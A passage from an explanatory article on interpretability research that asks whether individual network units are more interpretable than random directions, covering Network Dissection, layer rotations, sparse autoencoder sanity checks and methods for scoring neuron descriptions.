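2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image, filling in the gaps by interpolation.
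4. Mark the area where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. This is the unit's active region.
5. For each concept, compute the intersection over union (IoU), the area where the active region and the concept overlap divided by the area that either covers. Both areas are totals over the dataset, leaving out images with no labels of the concept's type.
6. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, and count it as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

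Bau and colleagues score a whole layer by the number of different concepts its units detect, which they call the number of unique detectors. Ten units that all detect dogs add only one to the count.

Suppose a set of images contains a million pixels. A unit's active region covers 5,000 of them, lamps cover 10,000, and the overlap is 1,000. The two areas together cover 14,000 pixels, so the IoU is 1,000/14,000 ≈ 0.07, and the unit counts as a lamp detector. Its precision p is 20% and its recall r is 10%. In general,

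1/IoU = 1/p + 1/r − 1,

which gives 5 + 10 − 1 = 14 here. A high IoU therefore requires good recall as well as good precision, unlike a good row of top images.

Some units score much higher than this. Zhou and colleagues found bus and airplane units with an IoU above 0.25 in two later networks. A unit with 40% precision and 40% recall would score 0.25, so even these units may miss much of what they are supposed to detect, as Gale and colleagues found for supposed bus detectors. The cut-off of 0.04 is a convention, but Bau and colleagues report that changing it did not change the networks' ranking.

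### Do people agree with the labels?

Bau and colleagues checked the labels against descriptions that people had written for AlexNet's units after looking at their top image patches. They kept only the units whose descriptions other raters accepted. Raters then saw 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and said whether a phrase described most of the patches. They did not know whether the phrase came from a person or from the program.

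| Layer | Units with an accepted description | Human descriptions that raters approved | Program's labels that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The program did best in conv5, the last convolutional layer and the one the researchers rotated. Raters approved 86% of its scene labels and 75% of its object labels there, but only 39% of its texture labels. In some disagreements, the program's label was close to the human one. For one conv4 unit, the program's label was "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

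This is a fairly weak test of the score, because the raters saw only the top patches, and a label that fitted only those would have passed. The researchers also limited the check to units that people had already described. They included no random directions, so the check could not show whether the program overlooks patterns in random directions more often than in units.

### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues set out two hypotheses. The first is that most directions in activation space show an interpretable concept, and units do so only because they are directions like any other. They call this the default assumption, citing Szegedy and colleagues. If so, rotating a layer should change which concepts appear but not how many. The second hypothesis is that interpretable directions are unusual and that training aligns them with the units. In that case, a rotation should reduce the number.

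They rotated conv5, a 256-unit layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of 2.4 million photographs of scenes such as kitchens and coasts. They drew a matrix Q uniformly at random from SO(256), the set of all rotations of a 256-dimensional space, by filling a matrix with normally distributed random numbers and then making its columns perpendicular and of length 1. If f(x) is the layer's output for an image x, the rotated output is Qf(x), and each of its 256 entries is a score along one random direction.

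This settles how the random directions were drawn, which the 2013 paper did not specify. The squares of a direction's 256 weights add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16 in size. The largest is usually a little under 0.2, so none of these directions is close to being a single unit.

The same program then scored the rotated layer on the same images and concepts. The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original, which contradicts the first hypothesis.

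They also tried partial rotations, Q^α, where α runs from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (full rotation). In the two-unit layer from the first section, turning the axes by 53 degrees gives v = (0.6, 0.8) and w = (−0.8, 0.6). With α = 0.5, the axes turn half as far, to (0.89, 0.45) and (−0.45, 0.89). In a high-dimensional space, the average cosine between a partly rotated direction and its original unit is about sin(πα)/(πα), which is 0.90 at α = 0.25, 0.64 at 0.5, 0.30 at 0.75 and 0 at 1. As α increased and the directions moved further from the units, the number of unique detectors fell, meaning the layer matched fewer concepts.

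Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on an AlexNet trained on Places365, a related set of scenes, and ten times on one trained on ImageNet. The number of concepts matched dropped in both networks, and it dropped further for Places365, where the units had matched more concepts before the rotation. The ImageNet result is the most relevant to the 2013 comparison, because Szegedy and colleagues also used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, though perhaps not the same layer.

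A fifth of the original count remained after the rotation, so some random directions match concepts. We would expect this if similar image patches cluster in the layer.

The 80% figure also measures variety, not the number of individual directions that had a meaning. If the same few patches topped many rankings, as the Snoop Dogg question did in BERT, many random directions could have matched the same few concepts. Each of those directions would then have been interpretable, but the count of unique detectors would still have been low.

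### Why the rotated network is just as accurate

The rotation costs the network nothing. Write the whole network as g(f(x)), where g stands for all the layers after conv5. Let r = Qf(x) be the rotated output, and define a new second half as

g′(r) = g(Qᵀr).

Qᵀ, the transpose of Q, reverses the rotation, so g′(Qf(x)) = g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)). The two networks give the same output for every image, but one has a much more interpretable layer by this score.

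The new network is slightly artificial, because its step for reversing Q was built in by someone who knows Q. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested whether a network could learn to use a rotated layer without being given Q. They took an AlexNet trained on Places365, froze it up to pool5 (the pooling step after conv5), and retrained the three later layers from scratch, with and without a random rotation of pool5's output. Accuracy rose from 50.3% in the original network to 51.9% without the rotation and 51.7% with it.

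Brown and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since retraining could not repair their rotated networks. The results differ because the two groups applied the rotation at different points. Brown and colleagues rotated a layer just before its nonlinearity, which changed what the nonlinearity did to each image. Zhou and colleagues rotated the output after the nonlinearity. The next layer first takes weighted sums of its inputs, so it can learn weights that absorb Qᵀ.

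### The "head" detector

Zhou and colleagues also showed rows of images like those in the 2013 paper, but with a score beside each row. For each of five concepts, they showed the top image patches for the conv5 unit with the highest IoU and for the random direction with the highest IoU in the rotated layer. For most of the concepts, the unit had the higher IoU and its patches also looked like a better match.

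The concept "head" was an exception. The top patches for the random direction looked so consistent that someone judging by eye would have accepted the direction as a head detector, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the unit's.

The way the program sets its threshold helps to explain how this can happen. Every direction is active at 0.5% of positions, so all active regions are about the same size. If a concept covers a share c of the total area, then

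IoU ≈ 0.005p / (0.005 + c − 0.005p),

where p is the precision within the active region. For a given concept, the direction with the higher IoU is therefore the one with the higher precision in its top 0.5%. The table shows how two head detectors might compare if heads covered 1% of the area. The figures are invented.

| | Heads among the top ten patches | Heads in the top 0.5% | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
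| Single unit | 10 of 10 | 60% | 0.25 |
| Random direction | 10 of 10 | 20% | 0.07 |

A viewer would caption both rows of patches "heads", but most of what strongly activates the random direction is something else, as with AlexNet's monarch unit. Visual inspection and the score can both be right, because they measure precision at different activation thresholds.

This is the most direct evidence that a random direction can pass the 2013 test and still match its caption less well than a unit does. But it is only one example, and Zhou and colleagues don't count how often such cases occur. Each direction was also the best of 256 for its concept, so the example doesn't show what a typical random direction looks like.

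For the other concepts in the figure, the units' patches usually looked better, yet the two kinds of row looked equally good in 2013. One likely reason is that the two studies worked in opposite orders. Zhou and colleagues fixed a concept and then looked for the direction that matched it best, whereas Szegedy and colleagues looked at the images and then chose a caption, which could be as general as needed to fit the row.

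### What gives units their advantage?

The rotation experiment shows that AlexNet's units are unusual directions, but it doesn't explain why. Godfrey and colleagues suspected the nonlinearity, since ReLU acts on each unit separately. If that is the cause, units should lose their advantage in a layer with no such nonlinearity.

They tested this with three networks trained on ImageNet. The first was a standard ResNet-50, in which each block adds its result to its own input and then applies a ReLU. The second was a ResNet-50 trained without this ReLU. The third was a ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design that has no nonlinearity at this point. They rotated the output of a block in each network and applied Network Dissection.

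| Network | ReLU at the output of the block | Interpretable directions as the rotation increased |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Yes | Fewer |
| Modified ResNet-50 | No | About the same |
| ConvNeXt | No | More |

Godfrey and colleagues plotted the fraction of directions that were interpretable. This fraction fell with rotation in the ordinary ResNet-50, which suggests that rotation reduces the number of meaningful directions as well as the variety of concepts.

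The two networks without the ReLU also had far fewer units that matched a concept. Removing the ReLU seems to have made units match concepts as rarely as random directions do. This also fits the similar pass rates for neurons and random directions in BERT, whose final embedding has no ReLU either. The two networks would have supported the 2013 claim for this kind of layer if every direction in them had been as meaningful as a unit in the ordinary ResNet-50.

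The modified ResNet-50 started with a low count, which left less room for a fall, so its flat result is weaker evidence than it seems. The rise in ConvNeXt doesn't have this problem, but it is hard to explain. If nothing in the layer favoured one set of axes, units and random directions should score about the same. The rise means the units scored worse than random directions, so something other than a ReLU may be affecting them. Godfrey and colleagues do not offer an explanation.

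They also prove that the only finite sets of directions preserved by all the changes ReLU allows (reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number) consist of the unit axes and their opposites. This result bears on the 2013 comparison.

We can see what this means in the two-unit layer. Suppose we double every activation of unit 1 and halve the weights that the next layer gives it. The network's output is the same as before for every image, and so is the ranking of images for unit 1. But the scores along v = (0.6, 0.8) change:

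| Image | Score along v before | Score along v after |
|---|---|---|
| White dog | 5.6 | 8.0 |
| Green apple | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Daisy | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Road | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The daisy moves from third place to second. A random direction's top images therefore depend partly on how each unit happens to be scaled, which doesn't affect what the network does. A unit's own top images don't depend on this scaling.

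However, a privileged basis is only a possible reason for the network to put one concept in each unit. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) ask when training would produce this result. (This is Junze Zhou, not the Bolei Zhou of Network Dissection.) They assume that hidden properties, called latent variables, generate the images. In one setting, each latent variable is zero or positive and has an exponential distribution within each class.

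If the layer has at least as many units as there are latent variables that matter for the labels, the best possible classifier represents those variables linearly, but its units could still be mixtures of them. Zhou and Klindt prove that the units must separate the latent variables, one to each unit, under further conditions. The main ones are that the numbers of units and latent variables are equal, activations cannot be negative, and activations are as small as possible for a fixed amount of variation.

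A simple calculation shows why these conditions favour separate units. Take two independent latent variables z₁ and z₂, each exponentially distributed with a mean and variance of 1. Compare three possible units with the same variance:

| Unit's output | Variance | Mean | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (z₁ + z₂)/√2 | 1 | 1.41 | 3 |
| (z₁ − z₂)/√2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The mean square measures how large the activations are. Adding the two variables makes it 50% higher than keeping them apart. Subtracting one from the other would make it lower than keeping them apart, but the output would often be negative, which ReLU doesn't allow.

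Zhou and Klindt trained small networks on artificial data with five latent variables to see whether this happens in practice. They measured the match between units and latent variables with a correlation that is 1 if each unit follows exactly one variable. Without weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, only 3 of 10 ReLU networks reached 0.9 within a million training steps. With the strongest weight decay they tried, all 10 did, with an average correlation of 0.994.

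With the same weight decay, even networks with no nonlinearity at the layer's output reached 0.968, so a ReLU there isn't always necessary, at least in this artificial setting. Godfrey and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out weight decay. The nonlinearity and the training method may both contribute to the advantage of units, and their relative importance may differ between networks.

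The condition on the number of units may matter for real networks too. Zhou and colleagues widened conv5 of a modified AlexNet from 256 units to 768. Accuracy stayed about the same, but many more unique detectors appeared. Widening further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, did not add significantly more. We would expect this if concepts had been sharing units for lack of space, though a wider layer also has more chances to match a concept.

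Zhou and Klindt compared four real image networks and found that, in all twelve pairings, units with higher interpretability scores tended to have closer counterparts in the other network. This is consistent with their theory, but they compared units only with other units, not with rotated or learned directions.

### Directions that score better than units

Even if units are more interpretable than random directions, some other set of directions may be more interpretable than the units. A random rotation is a weak baseline because it is chosen without regard to how the activations are distributed.

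Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, derived directions from the activations in the first two layers of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose scores are statistically independent. For each direction, they generated synthetic images at evenly spaced points from the lowest score to the highest to see how the picture changed.

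Earlier work on single units gave reason to expect seven properties, such as the angle of an edge or a contrast between orange and blue. ICA with 16 directions found all seven in both layers. PCA found five in the first layer and six in the second. In a test on 28 artificial filters that varied in three known ways, only ICA found all three.

The researchers judged all of this by eye and knew what they were hoping to see, which they describe as a risk of confirmation bias. They also made no comparison with random directions, whose image series might also have seemed to show a changing angle or colour. We therefore cannot tell from their results whether ICA directions are better than random directions or units.

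*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* scores directions with an interpretability index, which measures the similarity among a direction's top five images. The directions of cluster centres score higher than single units and higher than directions from PCA, ICA and a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's directions also score higher than single units.

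The researchers then split the units into a more interpretable half and a less interpretable half and looked for clusters in each. The cluster directions from both halves scored about equally well. Units that look uninterpretable individually can therefore be as useful in combination as units with clear top images. This supports one of Szegedy and colleagues' claims, that the space contains meaning that isn't visible in single units.

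But the index, like the 2013 experiment, uses only the top images, which favours directions aimed at clusters. The paper's other test is more convincing. A program did the forced-choice task that Borowski and colleagues had given to people, first with images from the extremes of the activation range and then with images from closer to the middle. Its accuracy fell for both kinds of direction but stayed higher for the cluster directions. The difference was largest when the program compared colours and smaller when it compared class labels.

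*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features* reports no result for random directions in either of its tests. Units score higher than random directions in Network Dissection, and cluster directions score higher than units on this index. We can't combine these rankings because the two scores measure different things and the researchers applied them to different networks. Random directions might do better on the index than on IoU. Dey and colleagues suggested using Broden to match their directions with labelled concepts, which would allow a comparison with units and random directions on the same scale.

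## Can the scores mislead in the same way?

In Network Dissection, a random rotation reduced the number of matched concepts by 80%, while the rows of top images in the 2013 paper showed no obvious difference between units and random directions. Scores can mislead in the same way as viewers' judgments, though their fixed rules may make them seem more trustworthy. Researchers choose the rule, and it can leave out most of the activation range or give a meaningless direction a high score.

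### What an IoU of 0.04 means

Suppose a unit is active on 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers 1% of them. At Network Dissection's cut-off for counting the unit as a detector,

overlap / (0.5% + 1% − overlap) = 0.04,

which gives an overlap of about 0.058% of the pixels. The unit's precision is then 0.058/0.5 ≈ 12%, and its recall is 0.058/1 ≈ 6%. So 88% of what activates this "detector" is something else, and the unit misses 94% of the concept. It still does much better than chance, since a unit that ignored the concept would have a precision of 1%.

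The same cut-off is stricter for some concepts than for others:

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Precision at IoU 0.04 | Recall at IoU 0.04 | Precision compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 23% | 46 times |
| 1% | 12% | 6% | 12 times |
| 5% | 42% | 4% | 8 times |
| 10% | 81% | 4% | 8 times |

A concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, as a common colour might, can't reach the cut-off, because even if every active pixel showed the concept, the IoU would be below 0.5/12.5 = 0.04.

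Bau and colleagues reply that the ranking of networks stays the same at other cut-offs. This is a good defence of using the score to compare networks, but it is less helpful for comparing units with random directions, because a count can exaggerate a small difference. Suppose every unit in a layer had an IoU of 0.045 and every random direction had 0.035. For a concept covering 1% of the pixels, the precision would be 13% for the units and 10% for the random directions, yet the number of detectors would fall to zero from the units to the random directions. The real differences are probably not all this small, but the full list of IoUs before and after the rotation would be better evidence than a count at one cut-off.

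The number of unique detectors can also fall because several directions detect the same concept. Suppose 120 units in a layer detect 60 different concepts, and after rotation the layer's directions detect only 12, a fall of 80%. The rotated layer could have just 12 detectors, one per concept, or it could still have 120, with ten per concept. The 80% figure for AlexNet doesn't distinguish between these cases.

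### Concepts that are not on the list

Network Dissection can only find concepts that someone has labelled. Two of the 2013 captions for random directions were "white dogs" and "dogs with brown heads". Broden labels colours, animals and parts separately, so a direction that responded only to white dogs would at best get the label "dog" or "white".

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared several programs that describe units automatically. They used SigLIP, an image-and-text model, to estimate whether each image showed the concept in a description, then correlated these estimates with the unit's activations. For units near the end of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Network Dissection's labels reached an average correlation of 0.12, compared with 0.24 for the best one-concept method. The researchers think Network Dissection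 scored lower because its dataset, Broden, lacks the animal species that such units often respond to.

Combining labels helped only a little. A method that joins up to three Broden concepts, as in "cat or dog", reached 0.14. Another method divides the activation range into five parts and describes each separately. It reached 0.15 with up to 15 concepts per unit.

Other evidence suggests that the vocabulary matters less. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP-Dissect, a program that matches units to words from any chosen list. Images generated from its descriptions activated the units 55% of the time with Broden's list and 58% with a list of 3,000 common words. However, the common words may not include many species either, so this doesn't rule out Oikarinen and colleagues' explanation.

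If a concept is missing from the list, the scores can miss a unit or a random direction that represents it. This biases the comparison only if the list suits units better than random directions, or the reverse. It may suit units better, because people label things they already have words for, and units may respond to such things more often than random directions do. The list also suits some networks better than others. Oikarinen and colleagues note that Broden's labels are a better match for networks trained on Places365. The Places365 network lost more concepts under rotation than the ImageNet one, perhaps partly because many of the ImageNet units' concepts were never on the list and so couldn't disappear from the count.

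Network Dissection also ignores differences among the lower 99.5% of activations, because it treats every position below the threshold as inactive. Two directions with the same active region get the same IoU even if, below the threshold, one responds moderately to the rest of the concept and the other to something unrelated. It still uses a much larger part of the activation range than a row of ten images does.

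### Scores computed from the top images

Some newer scores need no labels because they measure how similar images look. The simplest is the interpretability index from *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. A direction's top five images form ten pairs, so

II(u) = (1/10) × the sum of sim(xⱼ, xₖ) over all ten pairs,

where u is the direction and sim is a measure of similarity. The main measure, LPIPS, compares the responses of another image network to the two pictures.

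The researchers checked LPIPS against human judgement by having a program use it to take the forced-choice test. The program chose whichever new image was more similar to its closest match among nine strongly activating examples. Its agreement with people was at most 0.71 for the early layers of a ResNet-50, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This tested the similarity measure more than the index, since people never judged how alike a row of five images was. The test also used a network trained on ImageNet, while the researchers applied the index to one trained on the smaller photographs of CIFAR-10.

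The index measures how similar the top images are to each other, so the selection effect raises it. In the model of ten digit classes, with class means spread as widely as the noise, about four of the top five images along a meaningless direction show the same digit. If we count a pair as 1 when both images show the same digit and 0 otherwise, the index is about 0.66, compared with 0.10 for five random images. A direction that detects a single digit would score 1, so the index can still distinguish it from a meaningless one. But in the layer where each of ten units responds only to its own digit, nearly every random direction would also score 1.

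Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), turned the whole forced-choice test into a score, the machine interpretability score. It uses both strongly activating examples, E⁺, and weakly activating ones, E⁻. Let q⁺ and q⁻ be the two new images, where q⁺ is the one that activates the unit more. The program works as follows:

1. For each new image q, compute s(q, E⁺) and s(q, E⁻), its average similarity to the strong and the weak examples.
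2. Subtract to get Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻).
3. Compute the probability of a correct choice, p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and α is a constant that controls how confident the program is.
4. Average p over 20 pairs of new images.

The similarity measure, DreamSim, comes from networks that its developers adjusted to match human judgements of similarity. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel set α using human answers for 5% of the units judged in the 2023 experiment.

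The score predicts human accuracy on individual units very well. The correlation was 0.80, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that random variation in the human answers allows. Zimmermann and colleagues then used the score to predict accuracy on units that people had not yet been tested on. They picked the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and gave the forced-choice test to 236 new participants. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between. The correlation between score and accuracy was 0.85.

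This is strong evidence that the program can stand in for people on this test, but the score has the same faults as the test: the selection effect and success by elimination. As an example of elimination, suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.4 to both sets of examples, while q⁻ has a similarity of 0.3 to the strong examples and 0.5 to the weak ones. Then Δ(q⁺) is 0 and Δ(q⁻) is −0.2, so p is above one half even though q⁺ is no more similar to the strong examples than to the weak ones.

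Zimmermann and colleagues used the score on more than 70 million units from 835 networks, which they estimate would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. Every network's average score was between 0.80 and 0.91. The networks may be that similar, or the extreme images may make the test fairly easy for any network. If units and random directions both scored around 0.85, the same two explanations would be possible.

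| Score | Activations used | Main ways to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Top 0.5% of positions, as active or inactive | Missing concepts, uneven cut-off, repeated concepts |
| Interpretability index | Top five images | Selection effect |
| Machine interpretability score | Images from both extremes | Selection effect, elimination |

### How well do partly random features score?

A direct way to find out what a high score means is to compute it for something that should score badly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for language models. A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's activations x as a sum of features,

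x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

in which only a few of the activations zⱼ are above zero at a time. Each feature has two vectors. The encoder vector wⱼ determines when the feature is active, because zⱼ depends on the inner product of wⱼ and x. The decoder vector dⱼ determines what the feature adds to the sum.

The researchers trained ordinary autoencoders and three restricted versions in which one set of vectors stayed random or nearly random. They mostly used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, and autoencoders with 73,728 features. The table gives results for one common design, averaged over three training runs.

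| Version | What stays random | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Each dⱼ keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | Every dⱼ | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | Every wⱼ | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the sum reproduces. Probing measures how accurately the single most relevant feature indicates whether a text has some property, such as positive sentiment. Guessing would score 0.50. Editing measures whether researchers can change one fact in the model's output, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as which language Parisians speak.

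A fourth score used a language model in place of people to estimate how well people could describe the features. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each feature from up to 15 of its top-activating texts, then used the description to decide which of 100 texts activated the feature (half did). Fully trained features averaged 0.90 and soft-frozen ones 0.88, in a single run on 200 features of each kind.

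Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the restricted versions "match" fully trained autoencoders. The figures in their abstract, 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, come from two different restricted versions. Across 30 comparisons on several layers and models, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. But the differences were often small, considering that the restricted versions' features were supposed to be almost random.

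The soft-frozen version is also not fully random, because a unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, which leaves room to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which reduces that component to about 0.31, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. This room to learn therefore does not explain most of the result.

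The frozen encoder is the most relevant version for the comparison with random directions, because an autoencoder's encoder vector determines which examples come top, as the random direction did in the 2013 experiment. The two versions with restricted decoders could still learn when each feature should be active, which is what a description has to predict. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features in this design had a description score above 0.7. Trained and random features therefore look much less alike when the random part selects the examples.

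Korznikov and colleagues also compared images for trained autoencoders on four layers of CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text, and for copies of those autoencoders with random weights. For rarely active features, they showed images from the top of the activation range and from the 75th, 50th and 25th percentiles. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. This is unusually close to the missing image comparison because it includes random features and images from below the top. However, the researchers compared the images by eye, reported no scores, and compared random features with trained features instead of with single units.

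### What near-parity means

If two kinds of feature get nearly the same average score, a feature's score gives little evidence of which kind it is. Suppose trained features average 0.90 and nearly random ones 0.88, and scores within each group are normally distributed with an invented standard deviation of 0.10. If one feature is picked at random from each group, the trained one has the higher score only 56% of the time. If the averages differed by 0.20 instead of 0.02, that figure would be 92%.

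Nearly equal scores alone don't show whether the features are equally meaningful, just as the similar rows in 2013 didn't. Checking that requires knowing the right answer independently, which is possible with artificial data. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space and trained four kinds of autoencoder on it. When some directions were active much more often than others, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions. The fourth recovered 43%, so explained variance didn't show which autoencoder had best recovered the directions.

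Korznikov and colleagues therefore present their findings as a criticism of the scores, "not a verdict against [sparse autoencoders] as a paradigm."

Shi and colleagues note that every restricted version still had trained parts, so a good score for one does not show that training contributes nothing. They add that in the other two layers Korznikov and colleagues tested, the editing scores of trained and restricted versions were all near 0.5, so that measure is informative only for layer 12. They also point to a different editing task, which required changing a few features to alter how a small model completed a sentence. Autoencoders with a frozen random decoder did markedly worse on it than trained ones.

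A score can clearly separate trained models from random ones when researchers know what the model ought to represent. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment with models trained to predict chess moves, where researchers tried to reconstruct the board from autoencoder features. The reconstruction score was 0.85 for a trained model and 0.01 for a random one. But one high score was misleading because it depended on pieces still on their starting squares, which are easy to guess. In the first layer of the trained model, the score was 0.52 with those pieces and 0.01 without them.

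Network Dissection doesn't seem to give neurons and random directions nearly equal scores, since rotating the layer changes its result a great deal, though the cause of the difference is in doubt. To tell whether the index and the machine interpretability score have this problem, we would first need to know how random directions in the same layer score on them.

### Can a score detect a wrong caption?

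*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* proposes two simple tests for the scores themselves. It starts with six images, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit that responds only to the three pets. The table uses precision and recall as defined earlier. (The paper uses the two names the other way round because it treats the caption as a prediction of the unit's activity.)

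| Caption | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the IoU identifies "pet" as the correct caption. Precision, which is what a row of top images shows, is the same for "pet" and the overly broad "animal", and recall is the same for "pet" and the overly narrow "dog" and "cat".

The two tests apply the same idea to real units. The missing labels test starts with the best caption for a unit and deletes a random half of its labels, to imitate a caption that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds labels to random inputs until there are twice as many, to imitate a caption that is too broad. A good score should fall in both cases. The researchers tried 18 scores on units from image and language models and counted how often each score fell by more than 0.001.

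| Score | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when there were extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Precision among the top inputs | 99% | 0% |
| Difference in mean activation with and without the concept | 60% | 99% |
| AUC, the chance that an active input fits the caption better than an inactive one | 95% | 59% |
| Correlation over top inputs and random inputs, half of each | 88% | 60% |
| IoU | 94% | 99.8% |
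| Correlation over all inputs | 99% | 99.9% |

Only five scores passed both tests, including IoU and correlation over all inputs. Most of the others failed because concepts are rare. Suppose a feature is active on 0.2% of texts, and its description fits all of those and an equal number of others. In a test where half the texts activate the feature, the description is right about every active text and 99.8% of the inactive ones, so its accuracy is 99.9%. Over all texts, however, its IoU is only 0.5. The description scores that Korznikov and colleagues used have this weakness, which may be one reason why trained and soft-frozen features scored so similarly.

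The paper also says the human forced-choice test is closely related to AUC. If that is right, the machine interpretability score probably has trouble with overly broad interpretations too.

The researchers also tested the scores on units whose correct captions they already knew, such as the output units of a classifier. They measured how reliably each score ranked correct captions above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation over all inputs reached 0.88, IoU 0.81 and precision among the top inputs 0.67. Correlation may do better than IoU because it uses the full range of activations instead of a single threshold.

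These results favour Network Dissection's basic measure over inspecting top images, but the problems with its vocabulary and cut-off remain. The researchers describe passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient. The tests also change the caption while keeping the unit fixed, so they can't show whether a score is biased towards units or random directions.

### Asking people about the whole range

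Human raters could avoid the fixed vocabulary, but asking them about every image would be expensive. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that checking one description against the whole ImageNet validation set would cost about $600 with three raters per image.

Showing raters a random sample of images works badly because most concepts are rare. If a concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 validation images, a random sample of 90 has only a 9% chance of including one of them. The raters were also wrong about 13% of the time. At that rate, a rater who labelled the whole set would falsely report the concept about 6,500 times and correctly report it only 44 times.

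The researchers solve the first problem with importance sampling. They show raters more of the images that should affect the correlation most, mainly those that activate the unit strongly and that SigLIP scores as likely to contain the concept. They then weight each image by p/q, where p is its probability of selection in a purely random sample and q is its probability of selection in theirs. An image that was ten times as likely to appear counts for a tenth as much, which corrects for the uneven sampling. This method reached similar accuracy with about a thirtieth as many images.

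To deal with mistakes, they combined the raters' answers with a prior estimate of how likely the image was to show the concept. Suppose the prior is 1% and two raters both report the concept. The probability that it is really there is

0.87² × 0.01 / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) ≈ 31%.

A majority vote would have treated the concept as certain. Using SigLIP's estimate for each image as the prior cut the number of ratings needed by about another factor of five.

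With two raters and 90 images, each description cost $0.72. Oikarinen and colleagues evaluated five methods on 100 randomly chosen units from each of two image networks. Linear Explanations, the only method designed to describe the whole activation range, had the highest average correlation, at 0.19. The other four had between 0.12 and 0.16. The researchers suggest that these four did worse partly because they relied on top images, which made their descriptions too specific.

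The winning method, Linear Explanations, may have had an unfair advantage, because it used SigLIP to choose its descriptions and the evaluation used SigLIP to interpret the ratings. But Linear Explanations also came first when the researchers used the same prior for every image.

Even the best correlation was only 0.19, which means that the description accounts for about 4% of the variation in a unit's activations. Rating errors probably lowered the correlation, and no single phrase could account for a unit that responds to several things. Still, captions that sound right for the top images seem to leave most of a unit's behaviour unexplained. The study did not include random directions, so we don't know whether their correlation would be even lower.

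### Testing a caption on generated images

Ji and colleagues test captions on images that weren't used to choose the captions. Their program first keeps only units whose 99th-percentile activation is high compared with their median activation. It then clusters each remaining unit's top 20 images and proposes concepts for each cluster. Finally, it uses an image generator to create new pictures of each concept and measures how often those pictures strongly activate the unit.

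For one unit in a ResNet-18, the captions "small round beards" and "curly dense coat" both seemed to fit the top images. Generated pictures of the coat activated the unit 98% of the time, but generated pictures of the beards did so only 26% of the time, which is a reason to reject the beard caption.

On average, concepts from this procedure activated ResNet-50 units 86% of the time, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect and 45% for Network Dissection. This comparison probably overstates the procedure's advantage, because the procedure removes units without a clear response and discards concepts that fail a test on generated images. The final evaluation then uses the same kind of test. If half of a method's concepts scored 90% and half scored 30%, dropping the lower half would be enough to raise its average from 60% to 90%.

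The test also favours narrow captions. If a unit responds to all dogs, pictures of poodles will activate it every time, even though "poodle" is the wrong description. Top images have the opposite bias, towards broad captions, so the two methods are more useful together than alone. For AlexNet's monarch unit, the top images would support "monarch butterfly", and a varied set of new monarch pictures could show how many the unit misses.

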